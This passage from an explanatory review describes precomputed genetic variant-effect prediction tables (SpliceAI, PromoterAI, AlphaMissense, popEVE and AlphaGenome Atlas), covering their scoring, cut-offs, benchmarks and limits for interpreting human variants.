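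The files come in raw and masked versions. The raw files include every predicted change. The masked files set a change to zero if it strengthens a known splice site or weakens a site that the cell does not normally use, since neither is likely to cause disease. In SPINK1, for example, all three SNVs at letter 9 have a raw donor loss score of about 0.55, but exon 1 has no real donor site at the position where the loss is predicted, and Wu and colleagues found only normal RNA. Illumina recommends the masked files for judging patients' variants and the raw files for studying how genes produce alternative forms of RNA.

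### What the 50-letter window misses

SpliceAI uses thousands of letters of surrounding sequence to make its predictions, but the stored delta scores reflect only changes within 50 letters of the variant. Suppose a variant 120 letters before the end of a long exon removes a short sequence that helps the cell recognize the donor site at that end. The network may well predict a weaker donor, but the table could list a score near zero because the donor is outside the window. Running the same model with a 500-letter window would show the predicted loss.

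More often, the table flags the variant but leaves out part of what happens to the RNA. The SPINK1 example worked because exon 2 is only 32 letters long and both of its ends fit in the window. Most exons are longer. Dawes, Bournazos and colleagues (2023), in *SpliceVault predicts the precise nature of variant-associated mis-splicing*, examined variants from patients whose abnormal RNA a laboratory had already analyzed. With a cut-off of 0.2, SpliceAI correctly flagged 76 of the 86 variants it could score. The default window was much less useful for predicting the resulting RNA:

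| Change found in patients' RNA | Total | Found within 50 letters, cut-off 0.2 | Found within 5,000 letters, cut-off 0.011 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skipped exon | 73 | 3 | 61 |
| Newly used splice site | 44 | 13 | 37 |

Part of the improvement comes from the much lower cut-off, but only 19 of the 44 new splice sites were within 50 letters of the variant, so the other 25 would be missing from the stored files at any cut-off. In the wider search, 52% of the predicted skipped exons and only 17% of the predicted new splice sites were correct. Dawes and colleagues advise against using 0.011 to decide whether a variant affects splicing at all, because more than half of harmless variants would score above it.

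Their own solution, SpliceVault, is a lookup table of the splicing mistakes that cells occasionally make at each known splice site, as observed in 335,663 RNA samples. The four most common mistakes listed for the affected site included 96% of the skipped exons and 86% of the new splice sites in the same patients. SpliceVault cannot handle a variant that creates a new splice site, because the site would not exist in the other samples.

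The Broad Institute, a research center in Massachusetts, runs a popular website for SpliceAI scores. In May 2023 the site stopped offering Illumina's precomputed scores because of their narrow window and outdated gene list. It now runs the model on request, and the same update set the default window to 500 letters. The site also offers Pangolin, a splicing model trained on RNA measurements from several tissues so that it can predict how often a tissue uses each splice site. Software errors can affect scores computed on request. Between April and November 2024, one such error gave wrong Pangolin scores for about 28% of the variants that users looked up on the current reference genome.

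### PromoterAI and the direction of an effect

PromoterAI predicts whether a promoter variant raises or lowers a gene's activity. Its scores run from −1 to 1, with negative scores for lower activity. Illumina suggests cut-offs of ±0.1, ±0.2 and ±0.5.

Novakovsky (2025), one of PromoterAI's developers, describes training the model in two stages. In the first, it learned to predict laboratory measurements at each DNA letter around the starts of genes. These measurements show whether the DNA is open, which regulatory proteins bind to it and where the cell begins copying it into RNA. The model takes 20,480 letters of sequence as input, according to Illumina's *PromoterAI* documentation.

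After the first stage, the model often located a binding site correctly but predicted the wrong direction of change when a variant disrupted it. The team therefore added a second stage, training the model on rare promoter variants from people in whom the nearby gene was unusually active or inactive. These variants came from GTEx, a project that has collected both genomes and RNA from many tissues. Sitaraman puts the number of people at more than 800 in *AI Tool Identifies Disease-Driving Promoter Mutations*. Two identical copies of the network processed the reference and variant sequences, and training adjusted both copies so that the difference between their outputs matched the change in gene activity.

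Before its second stage of training, PromoterAI did about as well as Borzoi and better than Enformer. When the team gave those two models the same extra training, both improved, but PromoterAI still did better than either.

PromoterAI's precomputed table covers every SNV within 500 letters of a protein-coding gene's transcription start, the point where the cell begins copying the gene. According to Illumina's documentation, the starts come from version 39 of GENCODE. Each has about 3,000 possible SNVs around it. For example, the variant chr9:73364:G>A is 500 letters from the start of the gene WASHC1 and has a score of −0.0165, too small to matter under any of the cut-offs. Most enhancers are more than 500 letters from the start of the gene they affect. The SNV that lets many European adults digest milk is about 14,000 letters from the start of the lactase gene.

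### How well PromoterAI works

The developers tested PromoterAI on the genomes and blood protein levels of more than 50,000 UK Biobank participants. Its predictions correlated strongly with the protein levels. *Predicting expression-altering promoter mutations with deep learning* (2025) also reports that natural selection keeps the variants with large predicted effects rare.

The team then applied PromoterAI to patients with rare diseases in a British sequencing project. Variants with large predicted effects were unusually common in genes that matched the patients' symptoms. From this excess, the team estimated that promoter variants account for 6% of the genetic burden of rare disease. Splicing and promoter variants together account for 20%, according to Sitaraman. These estimates apply to the whole group of patients and do not mean that PromoterAI can diagnose 6% of them. Illumina also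 announced that PromoterAI, SpliceAI and its missense model PrimateAI-3D together double the number of diagnoses compared with looking only at variants that cut proteins short. Laboratories already examine missense variants too, so this baseline is low.

The sign of a PromoterAI score shows whether a variant is predicted to raise or lower a gene's activity, which can help connect the variant to a disease. *A WAS promoter variant underlying Wiskott-Aldrich syndrome in two kindreds* describes members of two families who had an inherited immune disease but no damaging variant in the coding DNA or essential splice sites. The researchers found a C-to-T change in the promoter of WAS, a gene that immune cells need. The variant's CADD score of 20.5 places it in the top 1% of SNVs for predicted harm. Its PromoterAI score of −0.746 is a strong prediction that the gene is less active, which fits a disease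 caused by too little of the gene's protein.

Predictions for promoters can also conflict with experiments. In *Promoter mutagenesis and a massively parallel reporter screen of the MAPT locus*, researchers tested SNVs in the promoter of MAPT, the gene for the brain protein tau. Every substitution in one stretch of seven letters increased activity, although the predicted effect was a strong decrease. The predictions of PromoterAI and AlphaGenome were also only weakly correlated across the promoter (0.153). The experiment may be wrong, because it measures a piece of promoter outside its normal place in the genome. Novakovsky reports that PromoterAI was better than this kind of experiment at identifying variants that matched patients' symptoms.

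### Using several tables together

A table for one molecular process can't cover all the ways a non-coding variant can act, so researchers often combine several tables. Gordenin, Sauty and colleagues (2026) did this in *Integrated map of somatic mosaicism across human tissues in 25 individuals* for mutations that people acquire during their lives. They sequenced up to 20 tissues from each of 25 deceased donors and found 536,127 single-letter mutations, more than half of them in sun-exposed skin.

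In a study that appeared on 3 September 2026, five days before the Atlas opened, researchers looked for mutations that might affect how cells work. They downloaded the precomputed tables for SpliceAI, PromoterAI and APARENT2, the model of RNA ends that also contributes to CADD. The APARENT2 table covers 100 letters on either side of known sites where cells end an RNA. None of these tables predicts gene activity in a particular tissue, so the researchers ran AlphaGenome on their own computers to predict it. They matched each mutation to the tissue it came from and scored every gene within a million letters.

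| Tool | Process | Cut-off | Mutations flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpliceAI | Splicing | Delta score of 0.2 | 578 |
| PromoterAI | Promoter activity | 0.2028 in either direction | 320 |
| AlphaGenome | Gene activity in the matching tissue | Change of about 15% | 240 |
| APARENT2 | Where the RNA ends | 0.5053 in either direction | 80 |

In total, the tools flagged 1,156 different mutations, about 0.25% of those found. The four counts add up to 1,218, so at most 62 mutations were flagged by more than one tool. Any one table would have missed at least half of the 1,156.

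Scores from different models have no common scale, so a PromoterAI score of 0.3 is not comparable to a SpliceAI score of 0.3. The team therefore set the PromoterAI and APARENT2 cut-offs at the top 5% of all possible SNVs in each table. Like a CADD rank, such a cut-off does not measure the chance of disease. The team used a much stricter SpliceAI cut-off of 0.8 in a separate search for mutations that drive the growth of cell clones.

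Combining narrow models can work as well as using one broad model. *GUANinE v1.1 reveals complementarity of supervised and genomic language models* added Pangolin's scores to those of Sei, a model of regulatory DNA. The pair separated harmful from harmless SNVs in ClinVar better than AlphaGenome did, using only about 10,000 letters of sequence to AlphaGenome's million. But the researchers could test AlphaGenome only on this task, and they combined the scores using a method taken from AlphaGenome.

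## AlphaMissense: predictions for 71 million missense variants

SpliceAI and PromoterAI predict changes in RNA and gene activity. AlphaMissense was built to predict whether an altered protein still works, which neither of them does. Google DeepMind released it on 19 September 2023, with scores for all 71 million possible human missense variants. These are less than 1% of the nine billion possible SNVs, but the average person has more than 9,000 of them, according to Google DeepMind's *A catalogue of genetic mutations to help pinpoint the cause of diseases* (2023). By the time of the release, sequencing had found more than four million different missense variants in people, and experts had classified only 2% of those as pathogenic or benign.

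### Two earlier catalogs, REVEL and EVE

REVEL (2016) learned from variants that experts had already labeled pathogenic or benign. It combines the scores of older predictors with conservation measures, and its developers optimized it for rare variants, according to *AI-Assisted WES Variant Interpretation in Neurodevelopmental Disorders*. EVE (2021) uses no clinical labels. As Brandes explains, it models how sequences vary within each family of related proteins and infers how well a variant fits the pattern. For example, if a family nearly always has leucine or isoleucine at a position, a change to aspartate, a very different amino acid, fits badly. EVE avoids the labeling mistakes that REVEL can learn, but it has only evolutionary evidence to learn from. AlphaMissense combines evolutionary evidence with proxy labels from living populations.

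### From AlphaFold to a variant score

AlphaFold is DeepMind's model for predicting a protein's three-dimensional structure. It takes the protein's amino acid sequence and an alignment of related proteins, mostly from other species. The alignment helps partly because amino acids that touch in the folded protein tend to evolve together. If one becomes bulkier, its neighbor often becomes smaller. To predict structures well, a network has to learn which positions depend on each other and which lie in the protein's tightly packed core.

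Google DeepMind built the model by modifying AlphaFold's code, according to *AlphaMissense*, its documentation for the released code. In pretraining, the network learned to predict structures and, like protein language models such as ESM-1v, to fill in hidden amino acids. Cheng, Novati and colleagues then fine-tuned it on databases of human and primate variation, as they report in *Accurate proteome-wide missense variant effect prediction with AlphaMissense* (2023). They labeled variants common in these populations as benign and variants nobody had seen as pathogenic.

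These proxy labels are very noisy. If about four million of the 71 million possible variants have been seen in people, some 67 million have not, many of them only because no carrier has had their DNA sequenced. The labels are still useful because, as with CADD's simulated mutations, harmful variants make up a larger share of the unseen group than of the common one. The developers also matched the two groups for mutation rate. Otherwise the network could have learned to label DNA changes that arise often as benign and those that arise rarely as pathogenic, without learning anything about proteins.

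The raw score compares how well the original and new amino acids fit at a position, much as GPN-MSA compares two DNA letters. AlphaMissense uses the normal protein's structure as context, but does not predict the altered protein's structure or stability.

The last step, calibration, uses ClinVar variants to convert raw scores to a scale from 0 to 1. On a perfectly calibrated scale, 80% of the ClinVar variants that score 0.8 would be pathogenic. The developers also used ClinVar to choose between versions of the model. Clinical labels therefore had some influence on AlphaMissense, as they did on CADD, although the network was not trained on them.

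### What the three classes mean

DeepMind divides the scores into three classes:

| Class | Score | Share of variants | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likely benign | Below 0.34 | 57% | About 40 million |
| Ambiguous | 0.34 to 0.564 | 11% | About 8 million |
| Likely pathogenic | Above 0.564 | 32% | About 23 million |

The cut-offs give 90% precision on ClinVar variants, so about nine in ten of the ClinVar variants classified as likely pathogenic are pathogenic. This figure applies to the class as a whole, and most variants in it score far above the cut-off. A variant just above it, at 0.57, is only slightly more likely to be pathogenic than benign.

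Precision also falls when harmful variants are rare, as they are in a patient. Suppose a laboratory has narrowed the search to 200 rare missense variants, one of which causes the disease, and AlphaMissense flags 90% of harmful variants and 10% of harmless ones. Its precision would be 90% on a test set with equal numbers of each. Among the patient's variants, it would flag about 20 harmless ones, and each flagged variant would have only about a 4% chance of being the cause. *A comprehensive framework for the interpretation of TTN missense variants* explains that clinical guidelines use stricter cut-offs than DeepMind's.

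DeepMind also published a larger table with all 216 million possible amino acid substitutions in more than 19,000 human proteins. At each position, 19 other amino acids could replace the original, but a single-letter change in the DNA can produce only some of them. For example, changing the triplet GTG (valine) to TGG (tryptophan) takes two letter changes, so only the larger table includes that substitution. Separate files contain predictions for about 60,000 alternative versions of proteins, but DeepMind tested these predictions less thoroughly.

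Another file lists the average score of all possible missense variants in each gene. Cheng and colleagues found that this average helps predict whether cells can survive without the gene. The average is particularly useful for short genes, because researchers usually look for a shortage of variants in the population, and so few are expected in a short gene that a shortage is hard to detect.

The tables are free to download, and Ensembl VEP can add the scores to a list of variants. But DeepMind released the code without the trained weights, so outside researchers cannot run AlphaMissense themselves. If a patient has two changes in the same protein, for instance, researchers can look up each change but cannot score the two together.

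### One variant from DNA change to class

One of the first variants in the catalog is chr1:69094:G>A, in OR4F5, a gene for a smell receptor. It changes the second triplet of the coding sequence from GTG, which specifies valine, to ATG, which specifies methionine. Geneticists write this substitution as V2M, where V stands for valine, 2 for the position in the protein and M for methionine.

To score V2M, AlphaMissense takes the receptor's sequence, the position, and the old and new amino acids. The result is 0.3296, just below the cut-off of 0.34, so the class is likely benign. With a score only 0.011 higher, the variant would have been ambiguous. The catalog lists these scores for four of the SNVs in the triplet:

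| DNA change | New triplet | Amino acid change | Score | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| chr1:69094:G>A | ATG | Valine to methionine | 0.3296 | Likely benign |
| chr1:69094:G>C | CTG | Valine to leucine | 0.2937 | Likely benign |
| chr1:69094:G>T | TTG | Valine to leucine | 0.2937 | Likely benign |
| chr1:69095:T>C | GCG | Valine to alanine | 0.2609 | Likely benign |

The other two changes to the middle letter are also missense. All three changes to the last letter still produce valine, so they have no row in the table. Two different DNA changes produce leucine, and they have the same AlphaMissense score because its scores depend only on the protein.

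### The first tests

AlphaMissense had an AUROC above 0.9 on ClinVar, higher than that of any other predictor its developers tested. Some of those other predictors had been trained on ClinVar, which probably inflated their results.

They also tested the predictions against laboratory experiments on 25 proteins. In these experiments, researchers make thousands of versions of a protein, each with one amino acid changed, and measure how well each version works, often by how fast cells that depend on it grow. A Spearman correlation compares the order of the measurements with the order of the predicted scores. It is 1 if the orders are identical and 0 if they are unrelated. AlphaMissense averaged nearly 0.5, again the best result.

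A month after the release, Ljungdahl, Kohani and colleagues (2023), in *AlphaMissense is better correlated with functional assays of missense impact than earlier* *prediction algorithms*, compared 39 predictors on similar experiments. They used 17,696 variants in five genes:

| Gene | Variants | AlphaMissense's correlation | Rank among 39 | Best other predictor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BRCA1 | 1,897 | 0.580 | 1 | PrimateAI-3D, 0.571 |
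| PTEN | 2,510 | 0.466 | 1 | DEOGEN2, 0.450 |
| KCNQ4 | 3,757 | 0.394 | 5 | PrimateAI-3D, 0.432 |
| MSH2 | 5,271 | 0.348 | 2 | PrimateAI-3D, 0.352 |
| DDX3X | 4,261 | 0.208 | 3 | MutationAssessor, 0.227 |

AlphaMissense was the only predictor in the top five for every gene, but when it ranked first, its lead was small. It also gave high scores to many variants that had little effect in the experiments. An experiment may miss some of a protein's roles, so a few of these variants could still be harmful. But ClinVar classifications mostly matched the experimental results, and several other predictors, including REVEL, also tended to overestimate harm.

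### Larger tests and the problem of circularity

The most thorough comparison so far, *Variant effect predictor correlation with functional assays is reflective of clinical classification performance* (Livesey and Marsh, 2025), tests 97 predictors against experiments on 207,460 amino acid changes in 36 human proteins. It excludes every variant listed in ClinVar or gnomAD to reduce any advantage from training data.

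Some predictors have no scores for difficult parts of a protein, which can inflate their average performance. Livesey and Marsh therefore compared predictors in pairs, using only the variants that both had scored. The predictor with the higher correlation won the comparison for that protein. AlphaMissense won 90.7% of its comparisons on average. Only CPT-1 did better, at 92.8%, and the difference could easily be due to chance. CPT-1 combines EVE and ESM-1v with further information on structure and conservation. Its developers trained it on experiments with five proteins, so Livesey and Marsh excluded those proteins when testing it.

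They then ran a second test with clinical labels. For each of 819 proteins, they measured how well 83 predictors separated ClinVar's pathogenic variants from other variants in gnomAD, most of them rare. The ranking changed a great deal:

| Predictor | Human data used in training | Rank on experiments | Rank on clinical labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPT-1 | None | 1 | Outside the top 10 |
| AlphaMissense | Population frequencies | 2 | 3 |
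| SNPred | Clinical labels | 13 | 1 |
| MetaRNN | Clinical labels | 18 | 2 |

SNPred and MetaRNN probably owe much of their success to circularity, because their training data included many of the test variants. Among predictors that use no human variants, win rates in the two tests had a correlation of 0.978. If SNPred had risen from 13th to first because it detects disease effects that the experiments miss, CPT-1 and similar predictors should also have shown larger differences between the tests. AlphaMissense came close to the pattern of the predictors that use no human variants, so training on population frequencies seems to have helped it only a little.

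Circularity can also arise at the level of whole genes. If nearly all the known variants in a gene are pathogenic, a model can do well by learning to give every variant in that gene a high score. Measuring performance separately for each protein, as Livesey and Marsh did, removes this advantage.

The organizers of CAGI, a community competition in variant prediction, dealt with both problems differently. They tested 60 predictors on 10,456 missense variants that had entered the clinical databases after a cut-off date. In a further analysis, they kept equal numbers of pathogenic and benign variants from each gene, which left 2,140 variants in 504 genes. Livesey and Marsh report that AlphaMissense, ESM-1v and EVE ranked highest after they excluded predictors that use a variant's frequency directly. Another group tested how well 24 predictors inferred traits of volunteers in the UK Biobank and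 a similar American study. AlphaMissense, ESM-1v and VARITY were the best three in the UK Biobank.

PrimateAI-3D may perform better relative to AlphaMissense than these tests suggest. Its developers at Illumina compared the two on new mutations in about 27,500 patients with developmental disorders, autism or congenital heart disease. PrimateAI-3D was better at distinguishing the patients' mutations from those of healthy people. It was also better on UK Biobank volunteers' traits and blood protein levels, while AlphaMissense was slightly ahead on ClinVar. Illumina has an interest in the outcome, but tests on patients and volunteers avoid the biases of clinical labels.

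The experiments are imperfect too, so a correlation of 0.5 may be better than it sounds for a leading predictor. *Why variant effect predictors and multiplexed assays agree and disagree* (Livesey and Marsh, 2026) examined proteins with more than one experiment. The experiments correlated with each other at only 0.61 on average, partly because they measured different functions. The ten predictors in that study, which did not include AlphaMissense, correlated with experiments at 0.43.

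### Results for single genes

Averages over many proteins are of limited comfort to a doctor with a variant in one particular gene. For some genes AlphaMissense works very well. *Systematic functional evaluation of CNGA1 missense variants associated with retinitis pigmentosa* describes an experiment on 82 variants in a gene linked to inherited blindness. AlphaMissense's scores had a correlation of 0.68 with the measured effects, compared with 0.64 for CPT-1, 0.55 for REVEL and 0.44 for CADD. (The original values are negative, because a high score predicts poor function.)

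Results for other genes have been much worse. *Genetic variant classification by predicted protein structure* reports tests of IRF6, a gene involved in cleft lip and palate, in zebrafish that lacked their own copy. The researchers counted a variant as benign if the human gene carrying it corrected the fish's abnormality. *Assessing the Utility of ColabFold and AlphaMissense in Determining Missense Variant Pathogenicity* covers variants in the acetylcholine receptor, which muscles need in order to respond to nerves. *Template Bias in AlphaFold 3 Impedes Analysis of Point Mutations* includes a test on the receptor for interleukin-11, a signaling protein.

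| Protein | Harmful variants classified as likely pathogenic | Harmless variants classified as likely benign |
|---|---|---|
| IRF6 | 19 of 19 | 3 of 18 |
| Acetylcholine receptor | 31 of 42 | 8 of 19 |
| Interleukin-11 receptor | 9 of 15 | 5 of 7 |

For IRF6, AlphaMissense found every harmful variant but also flagged 15 of the 18 harmless ones, so the class "likely pathogenic" was almost useless. For the interleukin-11 receptor, the more serious problem was that it classified four of the 15 harmful variants as likely benign and two as ambiguous. The older EVE can do better than AlphaMissense on a particular protein. *GOLF* compared the two on 32 variants in part of myocilin, a protein linked to glaucoma. AlphaMissense labeled ten pathogenic variants benign, whereas EVE found all the pathogenic variants and misclassified one benign variant.

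These tests are too small to give an overall error rate, and researchers may be more likely to write about a gene where a famous model fails. But the tests show that 90% precision across ClinVar doesn't guarantee the same precision for an individual gene. In *Making sense of missense*, Molotkov, Mardis and Artomov (2024) object to using one cut-off everywhere for the same reason. They consider AlphaMissense a reliable source of evidence, but roughly comparable to other leading predictors and much less of an advance than AlphaFold was.

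*Benchmarking AlphaMissense against ClinVar for Diagnostic Interpretation of Missense Variants in Inherited Retinal Diseases* notes that AlphaMissense's false alarms tend to occur in parts of a protein with a definite structure, and its missed harmful variants in disordered parts, which have no fixed shape. Livesey and Marsh found a similar pattern in their ten predictors. Compared with experiments, the predictors overestimated the harm of changes to large, water-repelling amino acids buried in the protein, and underestimated it in disordered regions and at charged positions on the surface. This is probably because such predictors rely heavily on conservation and structure. A disordered region may have little of either and still contain a short sequence that another protein must bind to.

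### What AlphaMissense cannot show

A high AlphaMissense score does not indicate how a variant harms the protein. The altered protein might fold badly, lose its ability to bind a partner, or become too active. In KCNQ4, a potassium channel linked to deafness, Ljungdahl and colleagues found high scores both for variants that reduced the channel's activity and for variants that increased it. As with CADD, a doctor choosing a treatment would need other evidence of how the variant acts.

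The difference also affects whether a variant causes disease. In CPA1, a gene for a digestive enzyme, variants that give the protein a harmful new effect are associated with pancreatitis, while loss of its normal function is usually harmless. Molotkov and colleagues report that AlphaMissense classified many variants that only reduced the enzyme's activity as pathogenic. Its scores may still correctly reflect that evolution disfavors these changes, even though they usually don't cause disease.

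AlphaMissense can also score a harmful variant too low. A small change can cause a gain of function while leaving the protein's structure intact, for example by weakening the part that normally switches the protein off. If the new amino acid also occurs in related proteins, AlphaMissense is unlikely to give the variant a high score. Livesey and Marsh observe that most structure-based predictors assume that harmful variants damage the structure, and so neglect other mechanisms.

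AlphaMissense cannot predict effects on splicing, because its input is the protein sequence. For example, the variant c.86A>G in the pancreas gene SPINK1 changes a triplet from GAG to GGG, so AlphaMissense scores the replacement of glutamate by glycine. But in the experiment by Wu and colleagues, most of the RNA from this variant lacked the whole exon, so it could not produce the normal protein with that one replacement. SpliceAI flagged a possible splicing effect for this variant, which a user who consulted only AlphaMissense would miss.

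The larger table has a similar limitation at the start of each protein, where AlphaMissense treats the loss of the first methionine as an ordinary substitution. The triplet for that methionine also marks where the cell begins translation, and without it the cell may not make the usual protein. For one protein in the table, replacing the first methionine with alanine scores 0.4673, which is in the ambiguous range.

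Like PrimateAI-3D, AlphaMissense is limited to substitutions. It has no scores for indels or non-coding variants. DeepMind later combined it with AlphaGenome in the Atlas's AVI score.

### popEVE and comparing severity across genes

DeepMind did not design AlphaMissense to rank severity across genes, which a doctor needs to do when a patient has a damaging variant in each of two genes. A variant that destroys a smell receptor may score as high as one that destroys a protein the developing brain needs, because both proteins stop working. The scores still contain some information about this difference, since their average for each gene helps identify essential genes.

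popEVE, from Debora Marks's group at Harvard Medical School and colleagues in Barcelona, is designed for this comparison. Orenbuch, Shearer and colleagues (2025), in *Proteome-wide model for human disease genetics*, describe it as a combination of evolutionary and human population data. It starts with scores from EVE and ESM-1v, which rank the variants within a protein. The developers then use the UK Biobank to adjust the scores so that they are comparable between proteins.

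Suppose EVE gives 100 variants in a smell receptor and 100 variants in an essential gene the same, apparently harmful score. If 30 of the receptor variants occur among the Biobank's volunteers but only one of the essential gene's variants does, people evidently tolerate the receptor variants much better. popEVE rescales the scores using a smooth curve that relates the original score to the chance of finding a variant in the volunteers. It fits this curve with a Gaussian process, a statistical method that infers the curve's shape from the data. Where there is too little evidence, the method pulls scores toward neutral.

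The adjustment depends only on whether a variant is present in the Biobank, not on how common it is. It also applies to all variants with the same original score, so popEVE cannot lower the score of a single variant just because a volunteer carries it. This makes popEVE less sensitive to differences in ancestry between the volunteers and a patient. *Deep generative modeling of the human proteome* (Orenbuch, Kollasch and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the work, compares a smell receptor gene with MEF2C, a gene in which damaging variants can cause severe disease. With EVE alone, the most harmful scores in the two genes overlapped. After the adjustment, the more harmful halves of the two sets of scores no longer did.

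The team tested popEVE on new mutations, absent from both parents, in about 31,000 patients with severe developmental disorders. A strict cut-off selected 1,163 variants, more than 15 times as many as the normal mutation rate would produce. With PrimateAI-3D, the excess was about twofold. Using the popEVE cut-off and a separate test that pooled the variants in each gene, the team linked 442 genes to the patients' disorders, 123 of them for the first time. Many of the newly linked genes make proteins that interact with those from known disease genes, which indirectly supports the findings.

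popEVE could also help when the parents' DNA is unavailable. In a group of almost 10,000 of these patients, 513 had a new missense mutation that popEVE rated as severe. When the team ranked all of each patient's rare missense variants together, inherited ones included, the new mutation came first in 98% of cases. Harvard Medical School reports that popEVE can also distinguish variants that lead to death in childhood from those that lead to death in adulthood, and that the team is now testing it in clinics.

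popEVE's strict standard makes it miss many pathogenic variants. It rates only 3% of possible missense variants as severe and another 4% as moderately harmful, while AlphaMissense classifies 32% as likely pathogenic. About 4% of UK Biobank volunteers carry a variant that popEVE rates as severe, so false alarms should be fairly rare. But most of the ClinVar pathogenic variants that Orenbuch and colleagues examined scored as ambiguous or benign, mainly in diseases that require two damaged copies of a gene. A patient with such a disease could easily have a causal variant that popEVE does not flag.

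## AlphaGenome Atlas: predicted molecular effects for nine billion variants

AlphaMissense has no scores for non-coding DNA. Google DeepMind released a model for that part of the genome, AlphaGenome, in June 2025. AlphaGenome predicts the results of laboratory measurements on DNA, such as how much RNA a gene produces in the liver or whether a stretch of DNA is open in a nerve cell. AlphaGenome Atlas stores the model's predicted changes in these measurements for every possible SNV.

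Like SpliceAI's delta scores, the stored predictions estimate molecular effects, but they cover thousands of measurements instead of splicing alone. DeepMind also combines them with AlphaMissense and other evidence in the AVI score, the single number the Atlas uses to rank variants.

### Predicting measurements from a million letters

AlphaGenome takes about a million letters of DNA as input and predicts a set of tracks. Each track is a series of values along the sequence for one kind of experiment in one tissue or cell type. For example, the values in an RNA sequencing track for the colon show how much RNA the experiment would detect from each letter. The model predicts 5,930 tracks for human DNA and 1,128 for mouse DNA, according to *Advancing regulatory variant effect prediction with AlphaGenome*.

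| Kind of track | What it predicts | Letters per value |
|---|---|---|
| RNA sequencing | How much RNA cells make from each part of a gene | 1 |
| Splicing | Which letters are splice sites, how often cells use them, and which sites they join | 1 |
| Accessibility | Whether the DNA is open to regulatory proteins | 1 |
| Protein binding | Where regulatory proteins attach, and chemical marks on histones, the proteins around which DNA winds | 128 |
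| Contact maps | Which distant stretches of DNA touch each other in the folded genome | 2,048 |

The input is so long because an enhancer can be far from its gene. Of 471 enhancer-gene pairs confirmed by experiments, 465 were less than a million letters apart. Earlier models had to trade input length against detail. SpliceAI makes a prediction for every letter but uses only about 10,000 letters of sequence. Enformer and Borzoi use hundreds of thousands, but they predict one value for each block of 128 and 32 letters, respectively, which can obscure the exact position of a splice site. *Predicting non-coding variant effects with AlphaGenome* (Murphy, Nagai and Koo, 2026) calls this a persistent tension in the field. Another tension is between predicting many kinds of measurement and specializing in one.

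AlphaGenome's network first detects short patterns in the DNA sequence and compresses it. The middle part of the network relates distant regions to each other, and the last part restores single-letter resolution. To train the network at that resolution, DeepMind had to split each sequence across eight processors, in pieces of about 131,000 letters.

AlphaGenome was trained on the human and mouse reference genomes and thousands of experiments on human and mouse cells, but not on measurements of individual variants' effects. It may learn, for instance, that a certain short sequence recurs where DNA is open in liver cells. When a variant destroys a copy of that sequence, the model predicts that the DNA there will close. It therefore predicts every variant's effect by extrapolating from differences between places in the genome to differences between people.

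### From two predictions to one number

Like SpliceAI, AlphaGenome scores a variant by comparing its predictions for the reference letter and the new one. A pair of predicted tracks can contain two million values, so AlphaGenome keeps only the relevant positions, such as the gene's exons for gene expression or the 501 letters centered on the variant for accessibility. A formula then reduces the difference between the two predictions to one number, the raw score.

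Google DeepMind's *How variant scoring works* gives the formulas for the newest version of the model. For gene expression it is:

raw score = log(mean with the new letter + 0.001) − log(mean with the reference letter + 0.001)

The mean is the average predicted RNA value across the gene's exons, and the 0.001 avoids taking the logarithm of zero when a gene is silent. According to *AlphaGenome-enabled analysis of non-coding regulatory variants underlying RHD expression with wet-lab validation*, the version behind the Atlas also scored expression as a logarithm of the ratio between the two predictions.

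DeepMind's example is chr22:36201698:A>C, a variant in the gene APOL4 with a raw score of −1.52 for expression in the colon. If the mean predicted value across the exons is 2.000 with the A, this score implies a mean of 0.437 with the C, because the natural logarithm of 0.438 ÷ 2.001 is −1.52 (0.001 is added to each mean). The model therefore predicts that the gene will make about 22% as much RNA with the C as with the A.

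The prediction has the right direction, since the GTEx project found less APOL4 RNA in carriers of the C. Fine-mapping gives this variant a probability above 0.9 of being the cause. When the team changed the letters around the variant one by one in the model, the letters that mattered to the prediction formed a sequence like that of a donor site. The C appears to break this site, so cells splice the RNA wrongly and end up with less of it. In a catalog with only an expression score, the variant would look like a problem with the gene's promoter or an enhancer.

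The other tracks use different formulas, so the same raw score means different things:

| Track | How the two predictions are compared | Meaning of a raw score of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Gene expression | Natural logarithm of the ratio | 35% more RNA |
| Accessibility | Base-2 logarithm of the ratio | 23% more signal from open DNA |
| Splice sites | Largest change in probability | A splice site's probability changes by 30 percentage points |

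The sign of an expression or accessibility score shows whether the variant raises or lowers the measurement. Splicing and DNA contact scores give only the size of the change.

DeepMind also combines the splicing predictions into a single score and offers it for every SNV as a 20.6-gigabyte download. Google DeepMind's *Scoring variants on their splicing effect* defines the score as the sum of the largest change in any splice site's probability, the largest change in how often cells use a site, and one fifth of the largest change in a junction, the link between two sites that the cell joins. If these changes are 0.6, 0.5 and 2.0, the score is 0.6 + 0.5 + 0.4, or 1.5. SpliceAI's cut-offs do not apply to this score, which can exceed 1.

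The comparison covers the whole gene, so it can include a splice site thousands of letters from the variant, which SpliceAI's stored scores leave out. The merged score does not show which site changed, so a user who wants to know has to look at the separate junction scores, which come with each junction's position.

### Raw scores and quantile scores

AlphaGenome's quantile scores put the different tracks on a common scale. DeepMind calculated raw scores for many common variants, and a variant's quantile score shows where its raw score would rank among theirs on the same track. For measurements that can go up or down, the scale runs from −1 to 1. The APOL4 variant's quantile score rounds to −1.00, so almost no common variant has a predicted decrease as large.

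Suppose a variant has a raw score of 0.2 for both expression and accessibility in the liver. If common variants rarely reach 0.2 for expression but often do for accessibility, only the expression score is unusual, and the quantile scores would show this. Quantile scores therefore help find the tracks where a variant's effect is most unusual. The raw score is still needed to judge the size of the effect, since a 5% change can have a high quantile score on a track where common variants do almost nothing.

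CADD's PHRED-scaled score ranks a variant among all possible SNVs, whereas AlphaGenome's quantile score ranks it against variants that many healthy people carry. Some of those variants have large molecular effects themselves, such as the one that keeps the lactase gene active in adults.

Both kinds of score measure change, so neither shows whether the DNA was active to begin with. If a gene's predicted mean rises from 0.01 to 0.02, the raw score is about 0.65, nearly the same as for a rise from 10 to 20, even though the gene in the first case is practically silent before and after. AlphaGenome therefore also has an active-allele score, which records the larger of the two predicted signals instead of their difference. Users can check it before relying on a large predicted change.

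### Running the model on the whole genome

Researchers had long used models to predict the effect of changing each letter in a short stretch of DNA. This is called in silico mutagenesis because it imitates a laboratory experiment on a computer. DeepMind applied it to one exon of the gene U2SURP and the introns on either side, and the letters with the largest predicted effects formed known splicing sequences. The Atlas extends the method to the entire reference genome.

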